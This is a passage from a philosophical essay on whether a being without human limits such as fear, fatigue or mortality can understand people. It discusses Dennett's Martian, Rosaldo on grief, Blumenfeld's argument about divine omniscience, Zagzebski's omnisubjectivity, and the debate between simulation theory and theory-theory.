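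The danger is that what is natural for us may not be natural for the people we interpret. Captain James Cook's ships reached Hawaii in late 1778, during a festival for the return of the god Lono. The Hawaiians wrapped Cook in cloth, held out his arms like those of the god's image, and made offerings to him. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins concluded that they took him for a form of Lono. Another anthropologist, Gananath Obeyesekere, thought this was a European myth. He found it hard to believe that sensible people could have mistaken a foreigner who didn't speak their language for one of their gods.

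Lukes compares Obeyesekere's approach to the principles of charity and humanity, which Lukes had endorsed for anthropology in 1982. This dispute persuaded him that he had been wrong. Obeyesekere's approach goes wrong by replacing the Hawaiians' good sense with his own. The Hawaiians believed that Lono came from beyond the horizon, so Cook's foreignness did not count against his being Lono. Lukes still holds that they must have reasoned logically and recognised objects and people much as we do, since otherwise nobody could say what they believed about Cook. Interpreters can rely on their own eyesight to judge what Paul would see at a party, but not to judge what the Hawaiians thought about gods.

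### Dennett's Martian

Grandy's rule helps an interpreter who makes human mistakes, whereas Daniel Dennett considered an observer so powerful that it would not need to interpret people. His essay "True Believers" (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we use what it is built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

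Dennett asks us to imagine Martians who are such good physicists that they never need to go beyond the physical stance. They see swarms of particles where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, and can predict days ahead which ink marks will record the closing value of the Dow Jones index. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they correctly predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords.

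According to Dennett, the Martians may still miss that many different events would count as ordering 500 shares. The broker could have used different words, or another broker could have made the call, and the market would have carried on in the same way. Similarly, Dennett says, someone who doesn't realise that various devices could replace a spark plug has not understood how an engine works.

He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and they hear her side of the call. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle.

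The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after an enormous calculation, which has to show, for example, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, which doesn't understand how anyone could know without that calculation that the person who got out at the shop would get back into the car. The human knew because people who have promised to bring their boss to dinner generally do what it takes to get there, whatever happens on the road.

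Dennett points out a flaw in his own story. The Martian is competing with the human, so it must already think of the human as having made a prediction and wanting to win. If it takes the intentional stance towards one human being, it is unclear why it wouldn't do the same for Mr Gardner. Dennett suggests that the human might have learned Martian and come in disguise. But he thinks the flaw is instructive, because nobody can compete with others or learn from them without treating them as having beliefs and desires.

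So the Martian lacks a pattern, which it seems able to learn. It already treats itself and other Martians as having beliefs and desires, and it could try the same with us. It would have to find out that people want to impress their bosses and that hosts often offer guests wine. None of this requires it to have a boss, get hungry or fear embarrassment.

Dennett argues that beliefs and desires pick out a real pattern and are more than a shortcut for observers who cannot calculate the movements of particles. Different ways of ordering shares have the same effect on the market, whoever is watching, so an observer who could calculate those movements would still miss something by ignoring the pattern. Our limits explain why we need the pattern, but an observer can recognise it without sharing them.

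The intentional stance works less well when people make mistakes. Stephen Stich, an American philosopher, gave the example of a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass and gives 11 cents change for a quarter. A perfectly rational agent would have given 13. Stich argued that we understand the boy because we make similar mistakes, and that we interpret people by their likeness to us rather than to an ideal reasoner. Dennett answered that in such cases there may be no exact fact about what the boy believed. Christopher Cherniak, a philosopher who studied the rationality of agents with finite minds, made a related criticism of theories that assume ideal reasoning. Stich's example shows that the Martian would also have to learn how people fall short of perfect reasoning, but it could do this by watching children give change, even if it never made arithmetic mistakes itself.

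Would the Martian then understand Mrs Gardner, or could it only predict her, as we can only predict Mr Lambert? Unlike him, she has reasons, and the Martian could say what they are. If it understood what it is to do something for someone else's sake, it might also see why they are good reasons. Dennett did not discuss how the call felt to her, the sort of question Thomas Nagel had asked about bats in 1974.

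### Geertz and Rosaldo on grief

Anthropologists had a more practical reason to ask what they must share with the people they study. Bronisław Malinowski was famous for urging them to grasp the native's point of view, but his private field diary, published in 1967, showed that he had often disliked the people he lived among. In "From the Native's Point of View" (1974), the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz asked where Malinowski's understanding had come from, if not from fellow feeling.

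Geertz answered that anthropologists study the words, images, institutions and behaviour through which people represent themselves to one another. They have to grasp the concepts people use effortlessly in daily life well enough to connect them with a theorist's more abstract ones. He compared this to getting a joke or reading a poem and denied that it requires any special closeness of spirit.

One of Geertz's cases was a young man in Java whose wife had suddenly died. The man greeted everyone with a fixed smile, apologised formally for her absence, and used mystical techniques to try to make his feelings level and calm. He told Geertz that one must be smooth inside and out. An observer who relied on their own experience of grief might have thought he was hiding his real feelings. Geertz made sense of him through Javanese ideas about the inner and outer parts of a person, both of which people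 should try to keep in order. According to Hoppe's *A Sorrow Shared is a Sorrow Halved* (2017), Geertz thought anthropologists had too often projected their own thoughts and feelings onto others.

Renato Rosaldo came to a different view through his work with the Ilongot of northern Luzon, in the Philippines. When he asked older men why they cut off people's heads, they said that grief filled them with rage and that they needed somewhere to carry it. They said that killing someone and throwing away the head let them throw away the anger too. Rosaldo thought this explanation was too thin and looked for a deeper one. He suggested to a man named Insan that the victim's death might cancel out the death of a relative, as in an exchange. Insan replied that somebody might think so, but the Ilongot did not.

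In 1981, Rosaldo's wife, the anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo, fell to her death from a cliff path during fieldwork in the Philippines. When he found her body, he was enraged at her for abandoning him. In "Grief and a Headhunter's Rage", which he included in his book *Culture and Truth* (1989), he wrote that he did not begin to grasp the force of what the Ilongot had told him about fourteen years earlier until then.

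Rosaldo had recorded the Ilongot's explanation correctly long before he saw how grief could produce a rage strong enough to make a man want to kill. His case is therefore good evidence that someone can represent another person's reason accurately and still fail to feel its force, and that an experience of one's own can change this. It also suggests that the experience may have to be a close match. His brother's death in 1970 had given him some insight into how parents grieve for a child, but not into this rage. Hoppe cites a similar point from the psychiatrist Laurence Kirmayer, that having had headaches doesn't necessarily enable someone to understand chronic headaches.

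Rosaldo might have been able to reach this understanding another way. He had set aside what the Ilongot told him because it did not look like an explanation, so perhaps he only needed to take them at their word. Other anthropologists think imagination or long acquaintance can be enough. According to Hoppe, Fainzang holds that an anthropologist who has never been an alcoholic can reconstruct what alcoholism is like, while Wikan emphasises regular participation in the other person's world.

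Hoppe's own interviews with Dutch families offer some support for Wikan. Thamara, whose father had developed dementia in his fifties, worked on a psychogeriatric ward. She found her colleagues there very understanding, whereas her friends did not know how to react. The colleagues worked with dementia patients, but Hoppe does not report that their own parents had the disease. Hoppe interviewed only patients and their families, however, so this is Thamara's impression of how well her colleagues and friends understood her.

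Rosaldo's sense of having understood the Ilongot also needs checking against what they felt, since a strong feeling of recognition could be projection. He was careful to say that his anger and theirs overlapped only in part, and he had never wanted to take a head himself. If understanding the Ilongot required exactly the same experience, Rosaldo would not have understood them either. He also wrote the essay partly for readers who had never suffered such a loss, which would make little sense if they could learn nothing from it.

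Finally, Rosaldo's case depends on his wife's mortality rather than his own. His rage came from losing someone he loved and could not get back. A being that could never die might suffer the same loss if it could become attached to someone who would die.

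## 1974 to 2026: whether a being without weakness can know what fear is

Renato Rosaldo had the Ilongot's own description of their rage for fourteen years before he felt anything like it. In the same period, philosophers of mind were asking whether any description can make up for a missing experience. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Thomas Nagel wanted to know what it is like for a bat to find its way by listening for the echoes of its own cries. We can learn how the sonar works and imagine hanging upside down in an attic, but this shows only what it would be like for us to behave like bats.

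Nagel thought we can say what another creature's experience is like only if we are similar enough to take up its point of view, and that we should expect less success the more it differs from us. Keller (2025), in *On Omnisubjectivity*, reads him as arguing that only a bat can know what it is like to be a bat. Nagel's claim about similarity is weaker than that and leaves open which similarities matter. We share some limits with bats, but as with Wittgenstein's lion, that is not enough for us to understand them.

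In papers from 1982 and 1986, Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact, including everything about colour vision, from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. Keller mentions two objections. David Lewis held that Mary gains an ability rather than a fact, and John Perry held that she comes to know an old fact in a new way.

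On all three accounts, Mary lacked something her books could not give her. The observer on the hospital ward is in the same position with exhaustion, and most of us are in it with some experience. Green (2026) points out in *Consciousness and the Divine* that each of us has had only a fraction of the experiences a human being can have.

### A God who cannot be afraid

Mary only has to leave her room. A being that could never be afraid has no such way out, and in 1978 David Blumenfeld used this to argue that the traditional God does not exist. His argument rests on concept empiricism, the view that only someone who has had the matching experience can fully possess certain concepts. As Nagasawa (2003), in *Divine Omniscience and Experience*, presents it, the argument goes roughly like this:

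1. An omniscient being fully understands every concept.
2. Anyone who fully understands fear, frustration and despair has felt them.
3. An omnipotent being cannot feel them, because feeling them involves a weakness that it does not have.
4. So no being can be both omnipotent and omniscient, as God is supposed to be.

Premise 2 has to be a necessary truth, because an omnipotent being could make it false if it merely happened to hold. In a parallel argument, a perfectly good being cannot have an evil desire, so it cannot know what having one is like.

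Without the theology, premises 2 and 3 amount to the strong form of the shared-limits claim, applied to a few feelings. They imply that a being that nothing can threaten or obstruct would not fully know what fear and frustration are. This conclusion is about knowing what an experience is like, not about understanding reasons.

Premise 3 is less secure than it looks. In *Divine Consciousness of Human Consciousness*, the philosopher of religion Linda Zagzebski (2026) discusses Robert Adams's 2022 suggestion that God could have a feeling of fear without being afraid, because God knows the future. A person who has the same feeling when facing an unknown future is afraid. The weakness would then lie in being afraid, and an omnipotent being could have the feeling without that weakness. People watching a horror film perhaps do something similar when they feel frightened while knowing they are safe.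 But they can be in real danger at other times, so the comparison does not show that a being that was never in danger could have the feeling at all.

### Alter's replies

Torin Alter argued in 2002 that even if God cannot feel fear, God could come to understand it in any of three other ways. Nagasawa rejects them all, mainly because they conflict with traditional Jewish and Christian beliefs about God. Those beliefs do not apply to a knower that is merely unlike us, so some of Alter's proposals may work better for such a knower than for God.

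One proposal is that God perceives fear in the minds of creatures, for example when someone dwells on their fear in silent prayer. Alter supposes that God created a frightened creature at the instant the universe began, so that there was never a time when God did not know what fear was. Nagasawa replies that God does not share human feelings, according to one traditional doctrine, and is self-sufficient, according to another, and so cannot depend on creatures for any knowledge. A God who learned about fear from creatures would also be omniscient only contingently, since they might never have felt it.

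All of these objections depend on doctrines about God. An ordinary knower can rely on others for what it knows, as we do. Its more basic difficulty is that it has no direct view of anyone's consciousness. Even if it had one, Zagzebski would object that observing a feeling is not the same as feeling it.

Alter also suggests that God could be acquainted with the components of fear and work out what they would be like together. Nagasawa objects by citing Thomas Aquinas, who held that God sees all things at once and does not reason from one to another. That objection again applies only to God. But Nagasawa also questions what the components of fear are. Alter offers the sensations that tend to accompany fear, but these may not be parts of it, and this objection applies to any knower. An invulnerable being might know what a pounding heart feels like and what it is to want something not to happen.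 If fear also includes a sense that one may be harmed, the being would still lack that part.

Keller gives better examples of the method. David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade. Similarly, someone who has seen a red cube and a blue sphere can imagine a red sphere. If so, we can sometimes know what an experience is like without having had it. But in both cases the imagined experience is close to ones the person has had, and Keller accepts that human imagination would not get Mary from black and white to red. He leaves open how far a more powerful imagination could go, and what experience it would have to start from. A being that had been startled or disappointed would presumably find fear easier to imagine than one that had never experienced anything unwelcome.

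Alter's remaining proposal is that God could know what fear is by creating false memories of it. Suppose I have never seen red, and while I sleep a surgeon puts my brain into the state it would be in if I had. I would wake up knowing what red looks like. Nagasawa answers that God has no body and so no brain to alter, and that a false memory seems to involve a false belief about the past, which an omniscient being cannot have. Alter had already said that God would know the memories were false. Nagasawa responds that one can believe something while knowing it to be false, but this is hard to accept. Someone who finds out that a vivid childhood memory is false can stop believing it and still have the image.

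A knower with a brain and no claim to infallibility could do what Alter describes, but one of Nagasawa's objections still applies to it. Anyone who supposes that God could be in the state a past fear would have left must assume that God could have been afraid, which Blumenfeld denies. The objection also applies to any being built so that it could never have been afraid, because there is no state that fear would have left it in.

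Jackson himself did not think that Mary had to see red to know what it is like. According to Nagasawa, he rejected concept empiricism because he thought, as Alter did, that false memory traces could take the place of the experience. Zagzebski (2025), in *Replies to Comments on Omnisubjectivity*, finds a similar story by T. J. Mawson convincing. In Mawson's version, Mary comes into existence with memories of a life she never led, including sensations of red.

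If these stories are possible, nobody needs to have felt fear to know what it is. But the surgeon needs a brain that can hold the trace, so the stories are consistent with Dilthey's requirement that one must have the capacity for a state of mind to understand it. People born without pain may or may not have that capacity for pain.

Christians might answer Blumenfeld more directly, since they believe that God became human and suffered. Keller thinks this would not help much, because experience varies so finely from person to person that living as Jesus would give God only a limited grasp of other human lives. God would have to become every conscious being to know all their lives by living them.

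Nagasawa later proposed a defence of his own, which McIntosh describes in a review of a lecture by Zagzebski. He argues that if God cannot possibly know what it is like for me to see red, then not knowing it is no defect in God's omniscience, just as being unable to make a stone too heavy for God to lift is no defect in omnipotence. This may save God's omniscience, but it does so by accepting that God does not know something about people, so it does not help to show that an invulnerable being could understand fear.

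### Perfect empathy

Zagzebski takes the opposite view, that a God who knows everything must know what our fears are like. Her 2008 paper *Omnisubjectivity* introduced that word for the property of accurately and completely grasping the first-person perspective of every conscious being.

Everyone agrees that Mary's state of mind changes when she leaves the room, and Zagzebski's argument does not assume that she also learns a new fact. An omniscient being must know both that the change has happened and what it consists in. Zagzebski holds that if two states differ in how they feel, one can tell them apart only by having the feelings, at least in imagination.

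Zagzebski makes a similar claim about points of view, using an example from Perry. A shopper with a torn sack of sugar sees a woman in a mirror trailing sugar across the supermarket, then realises the woman is herself. She stops and feels embarrassed when her thought changes from "she is making a mess" to "I am making a mess". Zagzebski says an omniscient being must be able to take up the shopper's point of view to know the difference between these two states.

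Keller objects that he can tell the two states apart because he has read Perry's article, and has taken up Perry's perspective only in a trivial sense. That seems right about the shopper, since we can say how her two beliefs differ. Only one of them makes her stop and clean up. The objection is less convincing about colour, because Mary could describe everything red does to people and still not know how it looks. Fear seems to fall between the two cases. Much of the difference between fear and anger is in what they make people notice and do, and an observer could describe this without having felt either.

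The words "at least in imagination" matter, because they allow a being to know a feeling that it has never had on its own account. Zagzebski's model for this is human empathy, which she analyses into five features. When A empathises with B:

1. A acquires an emotion like B's.
2. A treats the fact that B has the emotion as a reason to have it too.
3. A takes on B's perspective.
4. A does this for motives of A's own, such as affection or a wish to understand B.
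5. A is aware that the emotion is a copy of B's, and it loses its point once B's emotion has gone.

The requirement that B's emotion be a reason excludes panic that spreads through a crowd, which Scheler had also distinguished from understanding. Zagzebski illustrates the rest with an example from Julinna Oxley, whose friend's mother has died. The friend had a difficult relationship with her mother, whereas Oxley gets on well with hers. To empathise, Oxley has to imagine the loss as someone with her friend's history would feel it, perhaps with anger and guilt mixed into the grief, rather than imagine losing her own mother. She also remains aware that she is not bereaved, so she has a double perspective, her friend's and her own.

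This double perspective would let a being represent a weakness without having it. The being could take on a person's fear while knowing that it was itself safe. Zagzebski adds that a copy of a judgement is not a judgement. An observer could therefore follow the nurse's mistaken belief about the pharmacy without sharing it.

Emotions are a harder case. In 2008 Zagzebski wrote that a copy of an emotion is itself an emotion, so anyone who empathises with surprise feels surprised. This implies that if God empathises with someone who hates, God feels hatred. In 2025 she said instead that knowing what hate is like is not the same as feeling it, and cited Mawson's remark that remembering yesterday's headache does not set back one's recovery.

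These positions lead to different replies to Blumenfeld. If a copy of fear is fear, then an omnipotent being can feel fear on someone else's behalf, and premise 3 is false. If one can know fear without feeling it, premise 2 may be false. But the person who remembers the headache has had it, so the example shows only that one can know a feeling without having it now, not that someone who never had it could know it.

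Zagzebski accepts that human beings rely on their similarities to other people when they imagine what those people feel, and that they often get it wrong. Even when they get it right, they do not have knowledge if they were right by accident. This comes close to the weak form of the shared-limits claim. She does not explain how God could know what people feel without any such similarity, and says only that she knows of no reason to think it impossible.

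The double perspective also creates a problem, which she raised in her book *Omnisubjectivity* (2023). A man deep in despair may be aware of nothing else, but God, empathising with him, is always aware of other things too. She replied that we can sometimes imagine what it would be like for a feeling to fill our minds, and later confirm that we were right. Green (2026) objects in *Omnisubjectivity and Transformative Experience* that imagination might bring us close enough to recognise total despair when it came without giving us the experience itself.

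Having been through despair does not solve this problem either. Someone who remembers despair after recovering from it now has a life outside it, and so also sees it from a double perspective. McIntosh raises a related puzzle about perfect copies. A copy that differs from the original in any way is not perfect, but if it doesn't differ at all, it is hard to see why it is only a copy.

### Knowing what it is like not to know

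A being without weakness could at least try to imagine fear and despair, but ignorance is a harder case for a being that has always known everything. Lovering (2013) argues in *Does God know what it's like not to know?* that God is not omniscient, whether or not God knows what it is like not to know something. If God knows what it is like, there must have been a time when God did not know something, and if God does not, that is itself a gap in God's knowledge.

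Lovering thinks there is something it is like not to know. When he considers whether there is intelligent life on another planet and notices that he has no idea, he feels a slight shift from harmony to disharmony. He also thinks that knowing this feeling makes a being better. In his view, people who don't know how old the Earth is, through no fault of their own, deserve sympathy rather than ridicule, and sympathy means sharing the other person's state to some extent.

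He considers whether God could get this knowledge indirectly, for example by perceiving Barack Obama's mind or borrowing one of his memories. He doubts it, because God might learn only what it is like for Obama not to know something, which may not be the same as knowing what it is like not to know. That distinction matters little here, because someone who wants to understand Obama wants to know what it is like for Obama.

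Lovering also argues that God could not rely on imagination, since a being that had never been ignorant would have no reason to think it was imagining ignorance correctly. But there is a fact about whether it is imagining ignorance correctly, and a being that knows every truth would know that fact. Frise (2013), in *What God only knows*, also holds that Lovering has not ruled out that God could both know every truth and know what it is like to be ignorant of one.

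The shift that Lovering describes occurs when people notice that they do not know something. A nurse who wrongly believes that the pharmacy has verified a dose does not notice this, because a false belief feels the same as a true one. An all-knowing being would easily understand that feeling, since it knows what it is like to be sure. It would have more trouble understanding doubt and suspense, which are often part of fear. Adams argued that God is not afraid because God already knows the future.

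The dilemma arises only for a being that has always known everything. The tireless observer on the ward has had to learn things, so it shares at least this limit with the people it watches.

### The papers of 2025 and 2026

Green extends the problem from ignorance to discovery. He takes the idea of a transformative experience from L. A. Paul's book of that name (2014). An experience is transformative in the relevant sense if it is so unlike anything you have had before that you cannot know what it is like until you have it. A life of eating pineapple does not prepare you for durian, a fruit with a very different taste. Becoming a parent is a weightier example. Green then argues:

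1. Having a transformative experience involves going from not knowing what something is like to knowing it.
2. If God ever failed to know what something was like, God was not omnisubjective at that point.
3. If God always knew, God never went through the change.

So God either lacks some knowledge of experience or has another way of knowing what a transformative experience is like. Imagination does not seem to be enough. I can picture Mary's grey world and then the moment when she first sees red, and the red I picture may match hers exactly. But I already know what red looks like, so I don't discover it as she does. Green thinks that placing God outside time makes the problem worse, because God would then have the moments before and after the discovery in mind together.

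Ordinary people are in the same position. A mother of three cannot go back to not knowing what parenthood is like, and when she remembers her first weeks with her first child, she already knows how they turned out. Few would say this prevents her from understanding a new parent. If understanding a discovery required making it again, nobody who had learned something could understand a beginner.

Green calls this kind of knowledge "understanding from the outside." He argues that if it is good enough for God, we need not suppose that God imagines being us, and it is simpler to say that God perceives what we feel. On Green's account, everything God creates reflects God's being to some degree, so God can match our feelings to something in God's own life. A knower that did not create us could not count on finding a match in itself.

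In 2026 Zagzebski concluded that none of her earlier models is satisfactory. She holds that a conscious state includes the subject who has it, so no two subjects can be in exactly the same state. When Mary leaves her room, she learns both what red is like and what it is like for Mary to see red. On this view, an imagined copy of a person's pain leaves something out, and a God who perceives that pain treats the person as an object.

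Zagzebski also objects to Adams's proposal that God is a second subject of every human experience. She argues that the object of an emotion is part of the emotion, so if God were a second subject of Cain's hatred, God would hate Abel too. She also thinks two separate subjects cannot have the very same state. The only option she sees left is that God and I are a single joint subject of my experience, so that "we" feel my pain. She thinks this is defensible but is not yet willing to endorse it.

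If a conscious state includes its subject, even two nurses in the eleventh hour of the same shift cannot completely grasp each other's experience. Simmel held a similar view of individuality. An exhausted nurse may still come closer to understanding the other than an observer who never tires, and the weak form of the claim requires only that.

Keller doubts that we should want God to know our experience from the inside. He does not know what it is like to be his wife, but he says he knows her very well, and in some ways better than she knows herself. If God knew her perfectly in this second-person way, Keller does not see why she should be disappointed that God lacked first-person knowledge of her experience. Zagzebski answers that Keller's wife would be missing a great deal, because a God who knew her experience from her own point of view could love her more completely and judge her more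 justly.

His marriage is good evidence that one person can understand another deeply without knowing exactly how that person's life feels. But he, like his wife, is mortal and can be tired, hurt and afraid, so his example does not show how well he would have understood her without those limits.

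## 1986 to 2016: understanding by simulation or by theory

Keller's marriage is an ordinary case of people working out what someone else believes, wants and will do next, which they do all day, usually without effort. From 1986, philosophers of mind argued about how people do this, and the two main answers give very different roles to similarity between people.

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, explain the difference with an engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed. The engineer can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or build a model and put it in a wind tunnel. Theory-theorists think we predict people the first way, by applying a body of knowledge about minds, while simulation theorists think we use our own minds as the model.

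On theory-theory, I might predict the nurse on the ward like this:

1. I learn some facts about her. She gives this drug every day, nobody is free to check it, and she wants to finish her round.
2. I apply generalisations about minds, for example that people tend to skip a precaution if they think it is unnecessary and it costs them effort.
3. I derive what she will do.

Theory-theorists think our knowledge of psychology is tacit, so I can use the generalisations without being able to state them, just as most people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules of grammar. I also don't have to resemble the nurse, just as an astronomer doesn't have to resemble Mars to study it.

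Alvin Goldman joined Robert Gordon and Jane Heal in defending simulation theory in 1989. In an example of Gordon's that Davies quotes, I want to know what I would do if I heard footsteps in the basement. I pretend that I hear them, and then I decide what to do. Gordon thought I could predict other people in the same way, with adjustments for how they differ from me:

1. I take on the other person's beliefs and wants in imagination, including any that I do not share.
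2. I let my own reasoning run on them as it would on beliefs and wants of my own.
3. I reach a decision but do not act on it. Simulation theorists say that my decision-making is running "off-line".
4. I attribute the decision to the other person.

We explain what a person has already done by working backwards to beliefs and wants that would have led us to do the same. Suppose a stranger comes up to our table in a restaurant and speaks to us in a foreign language. Perhaps he speaks no other language and needs to ask us something, or perhaps he hopes to impress us. If several explanations fit, Gordon thought, we prefer the one that takes the least pretending, because it departs least from what we believe. A being with a very different outlook would find different explanations far-fetched, and so might settle on the wrong one.

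### Why likeness matters to a simulator

Goldman stated the conditions under which a simulation will be accurate even if the simulator has no theory. The simulator must start from the same mental states as the other person, or relevantly similar ones, and the same kind of process must then operate on both sets of states. Simulation therefore relies on likeness instead of the generalisations used in theory-theory. For example, I can simulate someone's decision without knowing how people make decisions, as long as I make them in the same way.

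This is a problem for a simulator with a better memory. Suppose that early in the shift, the pharmacist tells the nurse that a drug now comes in a stronger concentration. By the eleventh hour she has forgotten. An observer that never forgets recalls the warning at once when it simulates her, so it wrongly predicts that she will look for a colleague to check the dose. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, credit Heal with a similar point about human predictors. Sometimes a person recalls the deciding consideration only after a long search of memory, so a predictor who searches for less time may get the decision wrong.

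The observer can correct the error by leaving the warning out of its simulation, but only if it knows what people tend to forget late in a shift. That is a generalisation about human memory, so the observer has to use a theory for this part of the prediction, even if it simulates the rest. A second nurse might also get the answer wrong, because she may have forgotten a different message or remember this one.

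Simulation can also go wrong because, as Goldman argued in *Simulating Minds* (2006), people often fail to "quarantine" their own beliefs, desires and feelings, which then affect what they attribute to someone else. Stich and Nichols describe a predictor who is furious because she thinks somebody has deliberately erased her computer files. Her anger may affect the decision she reaches when simulating someone who is calm. This failure does less harm between people who are alike, because the other person may well be in the same state. If the observer's knowledge of the stronger drug affects its simulation of a nurse who has forgotten it, the prediction will be wrong.

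Young children sometimes seem to let their own knowledge affect their predictions of what others will do. In one experiment, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out, and his mother moves it to a cupboard. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box, but many children under four say he will look in the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is. Gordon thought the younger children could not yet replace their own belief with a pretend one. Stich and Nichols answered that the children might not yet have learned how people come to have beliefs, so the experiment does not favour either account.

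They thought another experiment, by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues, was harder for simulation theory to explain. A child and another person both saw that a container held only one kind of sweet. The experimenter then moved one sweet into a bag, out of sight of one of them, and told that one about the move. Four-year-olds who had not seen the move worked out what was in the bag. But when the other person had not seen it, most of the children said that person did not know what was in the bag. If the children had been simulating the other person, they should have reached that person's conclusion as easily as their own, since they were able to make the same inference.

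### Lottery tickets and mugs

In 1992, Stich and Nichols based their main objection to simulation on an advantage of wind tunnels. A good model plane will behave like the real one even in ways the engineer never expected. Similarly, if I predict people by running my own mind, I should reproduce their quirks even if I know little psychology, because I share those quirks. A theory, by contrast, can predict only what it covers. Stich and Nichols therefore looked for cases in which people are surprised by behaviour that they would show themselves in the same situation.

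In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer published an experiment in which people bought one-dollar tickets in an office lottery. Some chose their own ticket, and the seller handed one to the others. When the seller later tried to buy the tickets back, those who had been handed one asked for $1.96 on average, and those who had chosen asked for $8.67. Stich described the two situations to large undergraduate classes and asked the students what they would do. Almost none predicted the difference. In a later study, students watched a videotape of someone either choosing a ticket or being handed one, then guessed that person's selling price. Those who saw the person choose did not guess a higher price.

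Anton Kühberger and colleagues then tried to reproduce the original difference in four experiments, reported in *Choice or No Choice* (1995), and failed each time. Nichols, Stich and Leslie replied in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (1995) that the difficulty of producing the effect did not matter, because their own ticket buyers had shown it and the students had seen everything relevant on the tape. But the lottery is weak evidence against simulation, because the difference among those buyers may have been due to chance, which would have left the students nothing to predict.

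A study by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler, which Nichols and colleagues also cite, is more convincing. Students examined a mug with their university's logo, and some of them imagined owning it and predicted the price they would want for it. Shortly afterwards, the experimenters gave them the mug and offered to buy it back. In one group, students predicted an average price of $3.73 but actually wanted $5.40. Students who had made no prediction wanted $6.46. The predictors were as similar as possible to the people whose choices they predicted, since those people were themselves a few minutes later, but their average prediction was still almost a third too low.

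Heal replied that imagined beliefs and desires don't have all the effects of real ones. She claimed only that we can simulate someone when each thought leads to the next in a rational or intelligible way. Owning a mug does not make it a better mug, so she would not expect a simulation to predict the students' attachment to it.

Stich and Nichols objected in 1997 that this restriction explains nothing until Heal defines "rational". She meant something broader than strict logic, because she allowed for the shortcuts and habits that people rely on under pressure. Stich and Nichols compared the mug with a story by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport and arrive half an hour late for their separate flights. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes ago. In the study, 96% of readers said Mr Tees would be more upset.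 They are probably right, but both men missed their flights through no fault of their own, so it is hard to see why Mr Tees's extra distress is any more rational than attachment to a mug. If Heal counts a reaction as rational whenever people can predict it, no failed prediction could count against her view.

This objection seems right. Stich and Nichols suggested keeping the other half of Heal's reply, that imagined states trigger some of our mental processes but not others, and using experiments to find out which ones they trigger.

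Suppose a well-rested nurse imagines the eleventh hour of a shift. She may think "I am tired" while wide awake and conclude that she would do the check. She is as liable to fatigue as her colleague, but imagining it does not tire her. To correct her prediction, she, like the tireless observer, needs to know what tiredness does to people.

### Co-cognition

Heal also had an argument for simulation that does not depend on experiments. Suppose the nurse believes that the dose depends on the patient's weight, that the patient has lost ten kilos, and that the chart still shows the old weight. I can work out what she will conclude by thinking about doses and weights, without thinking about how nurses' minds work. Heal called this co-cognition, which she defined as "the everyday notion of thinking about the same subject matter" (quoted in Nichols and Stich 1998, *Rethinking Co-cognition*). She considered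 it an a priori truth that thinking about other people's thoughts requires co-cognition in the usual and central cases.

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, supports this with a comparison. When I wonder what would happen if it rained, I use my ability to think about actual rain, with something added. It makes no sense to suppose that someone could think about possible rain but not actual rain. In her view, I extend the same ability in another way when I think about your thoughts about rain.

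She also thought theory-theorists underestimated what their theory would have to contain. To predict what people will conclude from any combination of beliefs, it would have to cover everything they can think about and specify which facts matter when. Researchers who try to write down how people reason run into the "frame problem", the difficulty of stating which of the things a person knows are relevant to a particular decision. Theory-theorists have to suppose that small children have already solved this problem tacitly. Heal accepted that we also know some generalities, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she thought we could get from someone's particular beliefs to their conclusion only by thinking the matter through ourselves.

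Karsten Stueber defended a similar view in *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006), using Collingwood's idea of re-enactment. Stueber argued that a thought counts as a reason for acting only against the background of a person's other beliefs and aims. No set of generalisations can specify in advance which parts of that background will matter, so we have to take up the person's perspective and consider the reasons for the action from there. Stueber accepted that we also need theoretical knowledge when the other person's background is very different from ours.

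Nichols and Stich tried to show that co-cognition is not strictly necessary. They invented a New Age religion whose followers talk of a "kong", a "bekong" and a person's "Clear". Pam belongs to it, and Jack knows nothing about it. If someone tells Jack enough about Pam's beliefs, including which of these things she thinks lead to which, he can work out that she also believes their friend Sam will lose his Clear. Jack doesn't know what a Clear is, so he can't be thinking about the same subject matter as Pam. In a second version, he doesn't understand even words like "if" and "unless". He knows only that people who accept one pattern of sentence for more than three days come to accept another, and he can still make the prediction.

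Nichols and Stich replied that if Heal meant only that we would be lost in daily life without co-cognition, they agreed, and nobody had ever denied it. They are right that Jack can predict Pam's beliefs without it, but he does not grasp her reasons. He doesn't know whether losing one's Clear is a disaster or a relief, or why her beliefs about a bekong should make her expect it. Co-cognition therefore seems much closer to necessary for grasping reasons than for prediction.

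To co-cognise, one has to know something about the subject matter and be able to reason about it. One's beliefs about it need not be true, since, as Nichols and Stich point out, two believers in the same mistaken religion can follow each other's thoughts very well. One also doesn't have to be mortal, tired or forgetful, so an observer that knows enough about drugs can co-cognise with the nurse about doses. In *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside* (1998), Heal based this kind of understanding on shared rationality and said that she was not discussing how experiences feel.

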